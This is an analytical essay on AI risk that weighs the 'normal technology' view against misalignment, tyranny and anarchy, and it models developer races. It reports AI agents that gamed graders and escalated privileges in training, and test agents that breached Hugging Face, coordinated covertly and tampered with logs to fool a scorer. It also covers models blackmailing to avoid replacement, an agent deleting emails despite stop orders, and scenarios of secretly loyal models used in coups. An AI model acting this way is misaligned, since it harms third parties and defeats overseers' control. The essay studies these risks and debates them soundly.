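Narayanan and Kapoor face a version of the tyranny and anarchy problem. Restricting access to AI might contain a superintelligence, but it would also strengthen the few companies or governments allowed to have it. Making AI widely available would help people defend themselves, but it could release a system nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a compromise will work. They reject nonproliferation and choose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. That choice depends on their view that a runaway AI is unlikely.

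*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a government seriously trying to keep AI from spreading would need to license models and might end up controlling what researchers could publish. Controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is so hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the paper puts open models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

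Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Programs that find bugs far faster than any human have also been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an easy transition, because many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences.

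Nielsen doubts that resilience will be enough in the long run. Responding to problems as they appear has worked for most inventions, but it only works when new capabilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

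Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation wouldn't show whether it will happen.

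They doubt that an AI would ever get the chance to turn the world into paperclips. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it. A company would give an AI control over something important only after the AI had behaved well in many less important jobs.

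A deceptive AI could behave well in those jobs and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and protect whatever the model might attack.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, agrees that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is right, and it applies to AI's goals as well as its economic effects. A system could take decades to spread through the economy and still pursue goals that nobody gave it, though slow adoption would give people more time to notice.

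### How useful agents learn bad habits

The first argument against the instrument view is that customers prefer an agent that finishes a job to one that keeps stopping to ask for help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call handing over whole tasks an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the risks to discourage companies from giving up too much control.

In its August 2026 technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI says that an agent's persistence in trying other approaches when one fails is crucial for solving complex tasks but can amplify misalignment. OpenAI also admits that training cannot easily separate cheating from ingenuity, because an intelligent agent is often supposed to find shortcuts.

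OpenAI gives an example from training in which it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it. The automated grader marked the copy correct and rewarded it, which made the model more likely to do similar things again.

Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself more control of the computer and changed the time, and again it received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing became more common during part of a training run for the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

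OpenAI unintentionally taught the model to break into things because some tasks were broken, the model found a way around the problem, and the grader checked only the result.

This explains how training can produce means that nobody chose. Training would produce an end that nobody chose only if the model came to seek something even when it did not help with the assigned task. This might happen with access, if getting more of it helps with thousands of different tasks. Developers could find this hard to notice, because in most of their tests the model would be seeking access for the sake of the task.

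### Blackmail at an imaginary company

The best-known controlled study is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. In one experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

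In some versions of the scenario, the company had changed its aims, so the replacement model would not pursue the goal the original had been given. Blackmail here is an unauthorised means to an assigned goal. In other versions, the company said that the new model would have the same goal. Many models still resorted to blackmail, which is harder to explain as a way of doing the job and looks more like pursuit of a goal nobody had assigned, avoiding replacement. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

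These rates are weak evidence of how often a real assistant would blackmail anyone, because the researchers built the scenario to leave few other options and put information about the affair where the model was certain to find it. The models might also have treated the scenario as fiction. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. That is some evidence against play-acting, but the beliefs a model writes down may not determine its behaviour.

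Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, interpret such results without assuming malign agency. They argue that language models learn from a record of human behaviour that includes threats, ultimatums and unequal treaties as well as kindness. When a model has damaging information and little other leverage, it reproduces what people have often done in that position. They conclude that blackmail isn't a defect that developers can simply remove, and that a model doesn't need feelings or alien goals to be dangerous.

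This is a plausible account of where the behaviour comes from, but it doesn't settle whether AI is an instrument, since a person who learned blackmail from films would still be a blackmailer. If Sornette and colleagues are right, keeping models out of situations in which people tend to behave badly would help prevent the behaviour, as would training models not to behave that way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

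In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) observe in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that the break-in looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group.

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It kept the agents in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet, and it switched off safeguards that would have stopped them from hacking. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

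The instructions told each agent to exploit one particular flaw and said that any other approach would fail. Exploiting that flaw was often impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents stuck on impossible tasks then looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

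The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they thought the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on their search for solutions to steal. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test. But OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

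Around 700 agents took part between 11 and 13 July. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. The participating agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents recognised that this was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

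The investigators studied agents' records and found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

The evidence has important gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from the report. They could not run the main model themselves. They had over a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to be as independent as air-crash investigators.

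### Which grade of departure it was

The agents were competent and knew their instructions, so this was not mainly a malfunction. They broke into another company to pass a test, which is a clear case of using unauthorised means.

Some of their behaviour is harder to classify. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from them. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and pressured them to take part. An agent that gives up its own task to help strangers with theirs is no longer using bad means to do what it was told. This looks like an unassigned goal by the test of whether behaviour stops once it no longer serves the task.

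There are less dramatic explanations for this behaviour. Some of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own scores, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to unofficial channels. The agents may also have mistaken requests from other agents for instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear whether the agents had acquired a goal of helping each other or were following instructions from the wrong source.

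The agents also did less than people fear from an escaped AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that they reached the internet without any human's knowledge or approval but did not copy themselves out of OpenAI. Their model kept running on the company's computers, so the company could still switch it off.

### The case for negligence

In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests), the critic Eryk Salvaggio rejects the word "rogue". He argues that OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks with no solution, and left a route to the internet. He also thinks the number of agents is misleading because they were mostly one model running many times, so it isn't surprising that they had similar ideas and went along with one another. He calls them a "stochastic flock" and fears that talk of a machine mind will distract people from engineers' decisions.

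Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blames AI developers for inadequate controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the phrase "normal accident", associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems are so complicated, and their parts so closely connected, that serious accidents are inevitable.

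OpenAI's timeline supports much of this. Agents were leaving each other messages by mid-May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. After finding that agents had taken control of it, staff fixed what they could and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. According to the newsletter *AI #185*, OpenAI had also decided not to disclose an earlier incident.

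Salvaggio says that OpenAI did not even monitor the test. According to the timeline, staff received warnings but did not understand how serious they were, which seems worse in one respect.

After the attack, OpenAI tested how much the models' set-up mattered. The instructions and software it normally gives customers could reduce the models' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from a company with a strong interest in showing that its products are safe, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that developers can control a system whose aims they do not fully trust.

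A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough. Suppose these measures cut the share of agents that would break into something from one in ten to one in a thousand. A company running a million agents would still have a thousand that would do it, and those agents might find each other.

### Whether negligence is a complete explanation

The instrument view includes a claim about responsibility and a claim about explanation. OpenAI is clearly responsible for what its agents did. It built the model, chose the test and kept running it after several warnings, and nothing in the evidence excuses the company.

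No user wanted to harm Hugging Face, and OpenAI had told the agents to do something else. The motives of the people in charge therefore explain why the test took place, but not why the agents attacked this particular company. Unlike a virus's escape from a laboratory, the attack cannot be explained without the agents' own goals and beliefs. They wanted to pass the test, believed a scorer was checking their work, and thought Hugging Face might have information about it.

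Similarly, a dog owner who leaves the gate open may be legally liable if the dog bites somebody, but the open gate is dangerous only because of what the dog might do. Both negligence and agency help explain the bite. Salvaggio is right that people should ask who was negligent, and he gives good reasons not to imagine 1,200 separate minds. But even if the agents' reasoning is only a way of generating text, as he thinks, that text guided how they searched for targets and changed course when something failed, which is enough for them to have a goal in the modest sense used here.

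The agents' use of unauthorised means therefore weakens the instrument view as an explanation, even if their ultimate goal was the one OpenAI gave them. It weakens the view less as a guide to policy, because better isolation, limited access and monitoring are normal security measures, and OpenAI has since adopted more of them. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to stop the test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that a downstream defence worked before the developer's own controls did, though only after the agents had got in.

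Their argument about early tests holds up less well. They expected a badly behaved system to reveal itself in less important jobs and its makers to then redesign it. OpenAI's model did behave badly in training, but it was sometimes rewarded. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed the tests required for public release, although it took part in the attack without its usual safeguards. And a test harmed Hugging Face before anyone had given the research model a job.

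The investigation also gives mixed evidence on whether AI will help people detect deception by AI. Wijk and colleagues needed AI to study so many records in the time they had, but they had to trust a model that made errors they did not always catch. According to *AI #185*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that alignment is not keeping pace with capabilities and that models are quickly becoming harder to monitor.

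One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A commenter there offers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. The commenter may be right, but this would not be very reassuring, because developers are trying to build systems that try very hard to finish their tasks.

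### Other cases from 2026

*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes three cases besides Hugging Face, all from earlier in the year. One agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted the emails of an AI safety director at Meta while she repeatedly told it to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

The article may have been an unauthorised attempt to get the code accepted, though it is not obvious how attacking the engineer would help after he had refused. Deleting the emails could have been a malfunction, if the agent had lost track of the order to stop. Mining cryptocurrency looks most like the pursuit of an unassigned goal, because money is useful for almost anything and the agent apparently had no instruction to earn it. But Krueger says nobody offered an explanation, and without one it is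 hard to rule out that a person who wanted the money was behind it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and, Fowler reports, found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up message boards without permission. The AI systems in these cases appear to have used unauthorised means. The cases also suggest that OpenAI's mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because other organisations had similar problems.

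### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor say that research can resolve a speculative risk, so they should be willing to say what result would change their minds. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked well out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That would be evidence about how fast AI is advancing, but little evidence about whether AI has goals of its own, since a very capable assistant could be perfectly obedient.

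Evidence against the instrument view would be stronger if agents broke rules in ordinary use, with clear instructions, solvable tasks and the usual safeguards. It would be stronger still if they kept doing so when it no longer helped with the task and no other agent had asked them to. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to deceive a scorer, which can be described as trying too hard to pass a test. It would be harder to describe an agent that way if it hid its activity from the people responsible for stopping it. If AI proved much better than humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their main reasons for thinking that human control will last.

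The view that AI systems are actors with their own goals would be much weaker if developers could stop the bad behaviour with simple repairs, such as removing impossible tasks, no longer rewarding shortcuts and isolating agents properly. If the behaviour stayed away as models became more capable, it would look like a product defect that people had learned to fix. A brief improvement would not be enough to show this, because a model might also have learned to recognise when it was being watched.

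Researchers could test Salvaggio's argument by repeating the test in a sealed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face and truthfully telling half the agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. If those agents stopped attacking, that would show that their beliefs about the scorer had helped cause the attack. If they attacked just as often, it would seem less likely that their stated reasons had caused the attack, and the result would support the idea of a flock repeating learned patterns.

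METR has asked for deeper investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that the August reports answered only partly or not at all, including whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Independent researchers would need far more access than they had in six days at OpenAI.

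## Whether misaligned AI is a third kind of failure

If AI systems sometimes act against the wishes of the people who own and use them, as several apparently did in 2026, there are three views of what this means for the two-sided framing. On the first, the framing already covers misaligned AI, because an AI takeover would be a tyranny with a non-human ruler and a world of uncontrolled AI agents would be an anarchy with non-human members. On the second, misaligned AI is a separate kind of failure, because it defeats the remedies for both tyranny and anarchy. On the third, people shouldn't blame AI at all, because doing so excuses its owners.

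### A ruler that is not human

There is some support for treating misaligned AI as a form of tyranny or anarchy, because neither definition requires the ruler or the unrestrained actors to be human. Whether a general or an AI gives the orders may not matter much to someone who can't speak freely or vote the government out.

The remedies overlap too. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize power, and they think this danger closely resembles an AI takeover. Suppose the head of an AI company trains a model to look as if it serves the public while it secretly works for him. An auditor would have to find the hidden goal, and the job would be much the same if the model had picked up such a goal by accident in training. The paper identifies several measures that would help in both cases, including audits, monitoring, and security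 that stops insiders from tampering with training.

But a human tyrant needs subjects, whereas an AI that could run its own factories and power stations might not. If such an AI killed everyone, as in the ending of *AI 2027* that Buterin discusses, a single actor would have caused the kind of catastrophe that the tyranny-versus-anarchy framing usually associates with many actors. A human ruler could also cause such a catastrophe by starting a nuclear war, but he would normally destroy the things he wanted to rule.

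A bigger problem for reduction is that the two-sided framing is also a guide to action, and it treats spreading power as a protection against tyranny. If a hundred companies train powerful AI systems and one of the systems takes over, spreading power has helped to cause a tyranny. People can still call it that, but they can't keep assuming that spreading power makes tyranny less likely.

Something similar happened in Egypt in 1250. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub had relied on the Mamluks, slave soldiers he had bought and trained, partly because he distrusted other commanders. Soon after he died, they killed his son and took power. Sultans still ruled Egypt, so the outcome was a familiar kind of monarchy. But anyone who had counted the Mamluks only as part of the sultan's strength would have missed the danger. Reduction has the same weakness, because it describes the outcome of an AI takeover better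 than its cause.

### Orders that nobody follows

Most remedies for tyranny and anarchy change who gives orders to AI systems. Those remedies don't help if the systems don't follow the orders.

The Brookings commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) makes the related argument that existing regulations assume humans make the important decisions, or at least that the thing being regulated won't adapt to the rules. Financial circuit breakers, for example, detect abnormal trading patterns. They work against simple algorithms, but a more capable agent could learn to avoid triggering them. Nuclear safety depends on radioactive material staying where it is, whereas an AI system can be in another country within seconds.

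The commentary goes too far when it argues that tests before release are meaningless because AI agents keep learning afterwards. Regulators could require new tests after every important change, although a misaligned model that recognised the tests might still pass them.

The separation between misalignment and the other two failures, tyranny and anarchy, doesn't hold for every remedy, since air filters and antitrust law can work without obedient AI. Misalignment and tyranny are also hard to separate in practice. Anyone who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it a great deal, because most people would oppose the coup and couldn't easily be used to check the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that this trust would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself.

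The same discussion includes a case that is hard to classify. After a coup, the human leader believes he is in charge, but the AI systems are using him because a human figurehead is convenient for international politics, and they are almost certain to replace him eventually. Until then, the country would look like an ordinary dictatorship, but overthrowing the leader would not end it.

### What the risk lists include

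People who list AI risks without starting from tyranny and anarchy often put misaligned AI in its own category. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic AI risks into four categories, each with a different kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race comes from the competitive environment, and organisational failures are accidental. They call the cause of the fourth, rogue AI, "internal". For example, a system might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, or its goals might drift as its surroundings change.

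The malicious use category includes both terrorists who make biological weapons and rulers who use surveillance to make their power permanent. These are standard examples of anarchy and tyranny. So two dangers that are opposites in the two-sided framing share a category, while misaligned AI has a separate one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts "loss of control" under malfunctions, next to problems like invented facts and faulty code. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The category therefore covers misaligned AI, although "malfunction" is an odd word for a system that skilfully pursues a goal nobody gave it. A list of risks can include misaligned AI without giving tyranny its own section, since none of the report's eight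 sections on risks is devoted to the concentration of power.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses evidence from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) cites and still accepts that conclusion, but adds that evidence of specific capabilities for undermining control is growing.

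The *Singapore Consensus* also uses "loss of control" very broadly. The loss can be accidental or intentional, can involve one system or many, and can happen gradually as AI gains economic and political influence. It could begin with people deliberately releasing a highly agentic system. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as malicious use, because they sort risks by cause. Specialists evidently find a category for misaligned AI useful, but they disagree about its boundaries, and its usefulness doesn't prove that misaligned AI is a separate kind of failure.

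### Who takes the blame

Acemoglu, Lanier and Salvaggio all worry that talk of machines with minds of their own distracts from the people who profit from those machines. The worry is reasonable, because an AI can't pay damages or go to prison. If a company persuaded a court that its AI alone was responsible, the victims might have nobody to sue.

But the law already deals with property that acts in ways its owner doesn't want. Under the common law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it injures a visitor, even if he took every reasonable precaution. The rule is strict because everyone knows a tiger can be dangerous however careful its owner is. Employers also often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even though employees have their own intentions. Treating something as an actor can therefore increase its owner's responsibility.

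Naming the danger also makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A company whose AI broke into somebody else's computers might once have said that nobody expected it, but it would have trouble saying so now that an international group of experts has published a section on loss of control.

People who warn about AI's own behaviour often also want to hold companies accountable. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be legally liable for damage their systems cause, although they propose this as a remedy for malicious use. Brookings recommends liability rules, incident reporting and licences for high-risk models.

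Companies may still use the idea of rogue AI as an excuse, which is a good reason to describe incidents carefully. But even if the responsibility argument is entirely correct, a misaligned AI could be a danger that elections and antitrust law would not remove.

### When obedience is the danger

Making AI obey might reduce the danger from AI that disobeys, but it wouldn't by itself prevent AI-enabled coups, which work only if the AI does what it's told.

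Davidson and his co-authors consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to use such systems for a coup. A head of state could insist that military robots follow his orders above all others. The leader of an AI project could keep the best systems for himself and use them to take over robots the army already owned. He might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

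The leader of an AI project could also hide what he was doing:

1. He replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
2. He orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on when it designs its successor.
4. The army tests the latest systems, finds nothing wrong and starts using them.

Davidson and his co-authors illustrate this with a story set in 2030. Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence and fears that the Pentagon will turn it into a weapon. On the advice of an AI that only he can use, he has every new system made loyal to him, and none of his AI systems ever disobeys him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

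Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These show that a hidden loyalty is possible in principle, but not that it would survive many generations of new systems and get through military testing.

Brookings also warns about obedient AI, but it means AI that takes instructions too literally. If a company tells an AI to maximise profits, the AI might decide to get rid of regulatory oversight. That AI would be misaligned if the company would have rejected the method. Reeves's robots are dangerous to everybody else because they are aligned with Reeves.

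AI therefore has to be obedient enough for people to correct it, but not so obedient that one person can use it to take over a country. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant suggests giving AI a sense of its proper purpose, so that it would resist anyone who tried to use it for something else. This could stop Reeves, but if the developers had got the AI's values wrong, it might also resist their attempts to fix the mistake.

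Another participant objects to the suggestion for this reason and thinks people must always be able to adjust an AI's aims. In reply, someone compares the suggestion to training a model not to help anyone build a bomb, which seems like a good idea. They add that such training would become unsafe in a much smarter model unless developers got far better at teaching it good values.

It might help to separate refusing from resisting. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd but hands over his rifle when told to is different from one who shoots his officers. An AI could refuse to take part in a coup and still let people retrain it or switch it off. Developers could then change its values if they were wrong. The weakness is that Reeves could also retrain the AI until it no longer refused.

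So people also have to protect the training process from whoever runs the project. This includes controlling "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. One participant asks why companies make such models at all, since anyone who got hold of one would have the obedient AI that a coup requires. Someone suggests in reply that companies make them only for particular tests and then delete them.

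Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before seizing power. But they say that some safeguards, such as government oversight, are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that leaders might consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. They also argue that even powerful people have a reason to agree to safeguards now, because none of them knows who would otherwise end up in control.

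### Adding a third risk

The two-sided framing usually leads to the conclusion that control of AI should be neither too concentrated nor too dispersed. Some invented percentages show how a third risk could change that conclusion. Suppose that the only possible disasters are tyranny, anarchy and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, that they are equally bad, and that at most one can happen, so their probabilities can be added.

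| | Dispersed control | Middle | Concentrated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Anarchy | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total without misalignment** | **17** | **10** | **17** |
| Misalignment, if constant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **20** | **27** |
| Misalignment, if it falls with concentration | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| **Total** | **37** | **22** | **20** |
| Misalignment, if it rises with concentration | 3 | 12 | 20 |
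| **Total** | **20** | **22** | **37** |

Without misalignment, the middle position between tyranny and anarchy is safest. A constant misalignment risk adds 10 points at every position, so their ranking doesn't change. But misalignment then makes up half of the risk in the middle, so a society could balance tyranny and anarchy perfectly and still be in serious danger.

Concentrated control is safest if misalignment risk falls steeply enough as control becomes more concentrated, and dispersed control is safest if that risk rises steeply enough. Before misalignment is counted, concentrated control is 7 points riskier than the middle, so misalignment risk has to fall by more than 7 points from the middle to concentrated control for concentration to be safest. In the table it falls by 9. If it fell by only 5, the middle would still be safest.

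The figures are also a problem for reduction. If every disaster caused by misaligned AI counts as a tyranny, and the risk of such disasters falls as control becomes more concentrated, the total risk of tyranny is 22% under dispersed control, 17% in the middle and 18% under concentrated control. Dispersed control, which is supposed to prevent tyranny, then has the highest risk of it.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that all three disasters are equally bad. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. Another participant in the discussion considers the possibility that a human takeover is only a tenth as bad and would prevent an AI takeover. A human takeover would then be the better outcome whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. If tyranny counts for a tenth as much in the table, concentration is safest even when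 misalignment risk is constant, with the totals becoming 25.2, 15.5 and 13.5.

This argument depends on a human takeover preventing an AI takeover, but a coup leader who had to trust his AI might cause an AI takeover instead. Someone, apparently one of the co-authors, replied that measures against coups don't typically make an AI takeover more likely, and that people should check each measure's effects separately.

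### Why racing might favour concentration

The best-known reason to expect concentration to reduce misalignment risk is that developers racing one another neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

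A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous if it did, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then

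1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

If *μ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers these to 0% and 60%. The main result is that more teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely, especially when skipping precautions helps a team more than skill does.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. With two teams and the same values of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, because a weak team knows it must take more risks to win. In this example, the risk is also 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, where the leader becomes less careful when a rival is close behind.

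Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than skipping precautions. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model explains why racing adds risk, but it assumes that full precautions guarantee success. In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to take risks and is therefore always safe, but a real monopolist could take every known precaution and still build a misaligned AI.

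What people expect the winner to get also matters. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the reasoning of developers who expect a single AI to end up controlling the future. Their best strategy seems to be to work on alignment while racing, and to compromise on safety only as much as winning requires. But they can't easily tell how much that is, because they don't know how close their rivals are. In this case, expecting extreme concentration helps cause a race, even though concentration is supposed to prevent one.

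Merging companies might therefore reduce the number of racers without making the race much safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks how much China would speed up in response if Western countries centralised their work. In the no-information version of Armstrong and his co-authors' model, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% risk of disaster when *μ* is 1. If they became two national projects with the same enmity, the risk would fall to zero. But if the two countries' fear of each other raised their enmity to 1, the risk would fall only to 50%.

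### Why a single project might be more dangerous

Concentration could also increase misalignment risk, because a single project is a single point of failure. As Buterin warns, nobody would have countermeasures if its AI turned out to be misaligned.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each project has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned AI. With one project, the risk is 10%. With five independent projects, the risk depends on whether aligned AIs can stop misaligned ones. If one misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe, the risk rises to about 41%. If a single aligned AI could stop all the misaligned ones, a catastrophe would require all five to be misaligned, and the risk would be 0.001%.

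Real projects aren't independent, since they use similar methods and data. In the extreme case, either all five would produce misaligned AI or none would. The risk would then be 10% however many projects there were, which is the constant risk in the table.

A single project might also give its AI more opportunities to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. A government with only one advanced AI might use it in the army, the power grid and the tax office, which would make it hard to switch off.

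Security also matters, because the theft of AI could suddenly disperse control that had been concentrated. Forethought thinks a single project would have fewer systems to protect, but not necessarily fewer components to secure. It would have more resources for security, but it might also provoke larger and earlier attacks.

Forethought is very unsure whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would increase the risks from concentrated power. That reason is strongest if the AI obeys whoever runs the project. If the AI doesn't, the question is whether a central project would be more or less likely to build a misaligned AI, which depends on how much it would reduce racing.

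Control of AI can also be concentrated in some respects and dispersed in others. The racing model counts the teams trying to build the first powerful AI, not the people who use it afterwards. One company could build a system and sell it to a billion people, which might avoid a race but make misuse more likely. Or fifty companies could race to build systems that only governments were allowed to use, which could be dangerous in itself and also create a serious risk of tyranny.

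Some measures could reduce misalignment risk without making control much more concentrated or dispersed. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust between rival groups and steering research towards methods in which taking risks gives little advantage. A treaty that slowed all developers equally would also make the race less intense, although somebody would need enough power to enforce it.
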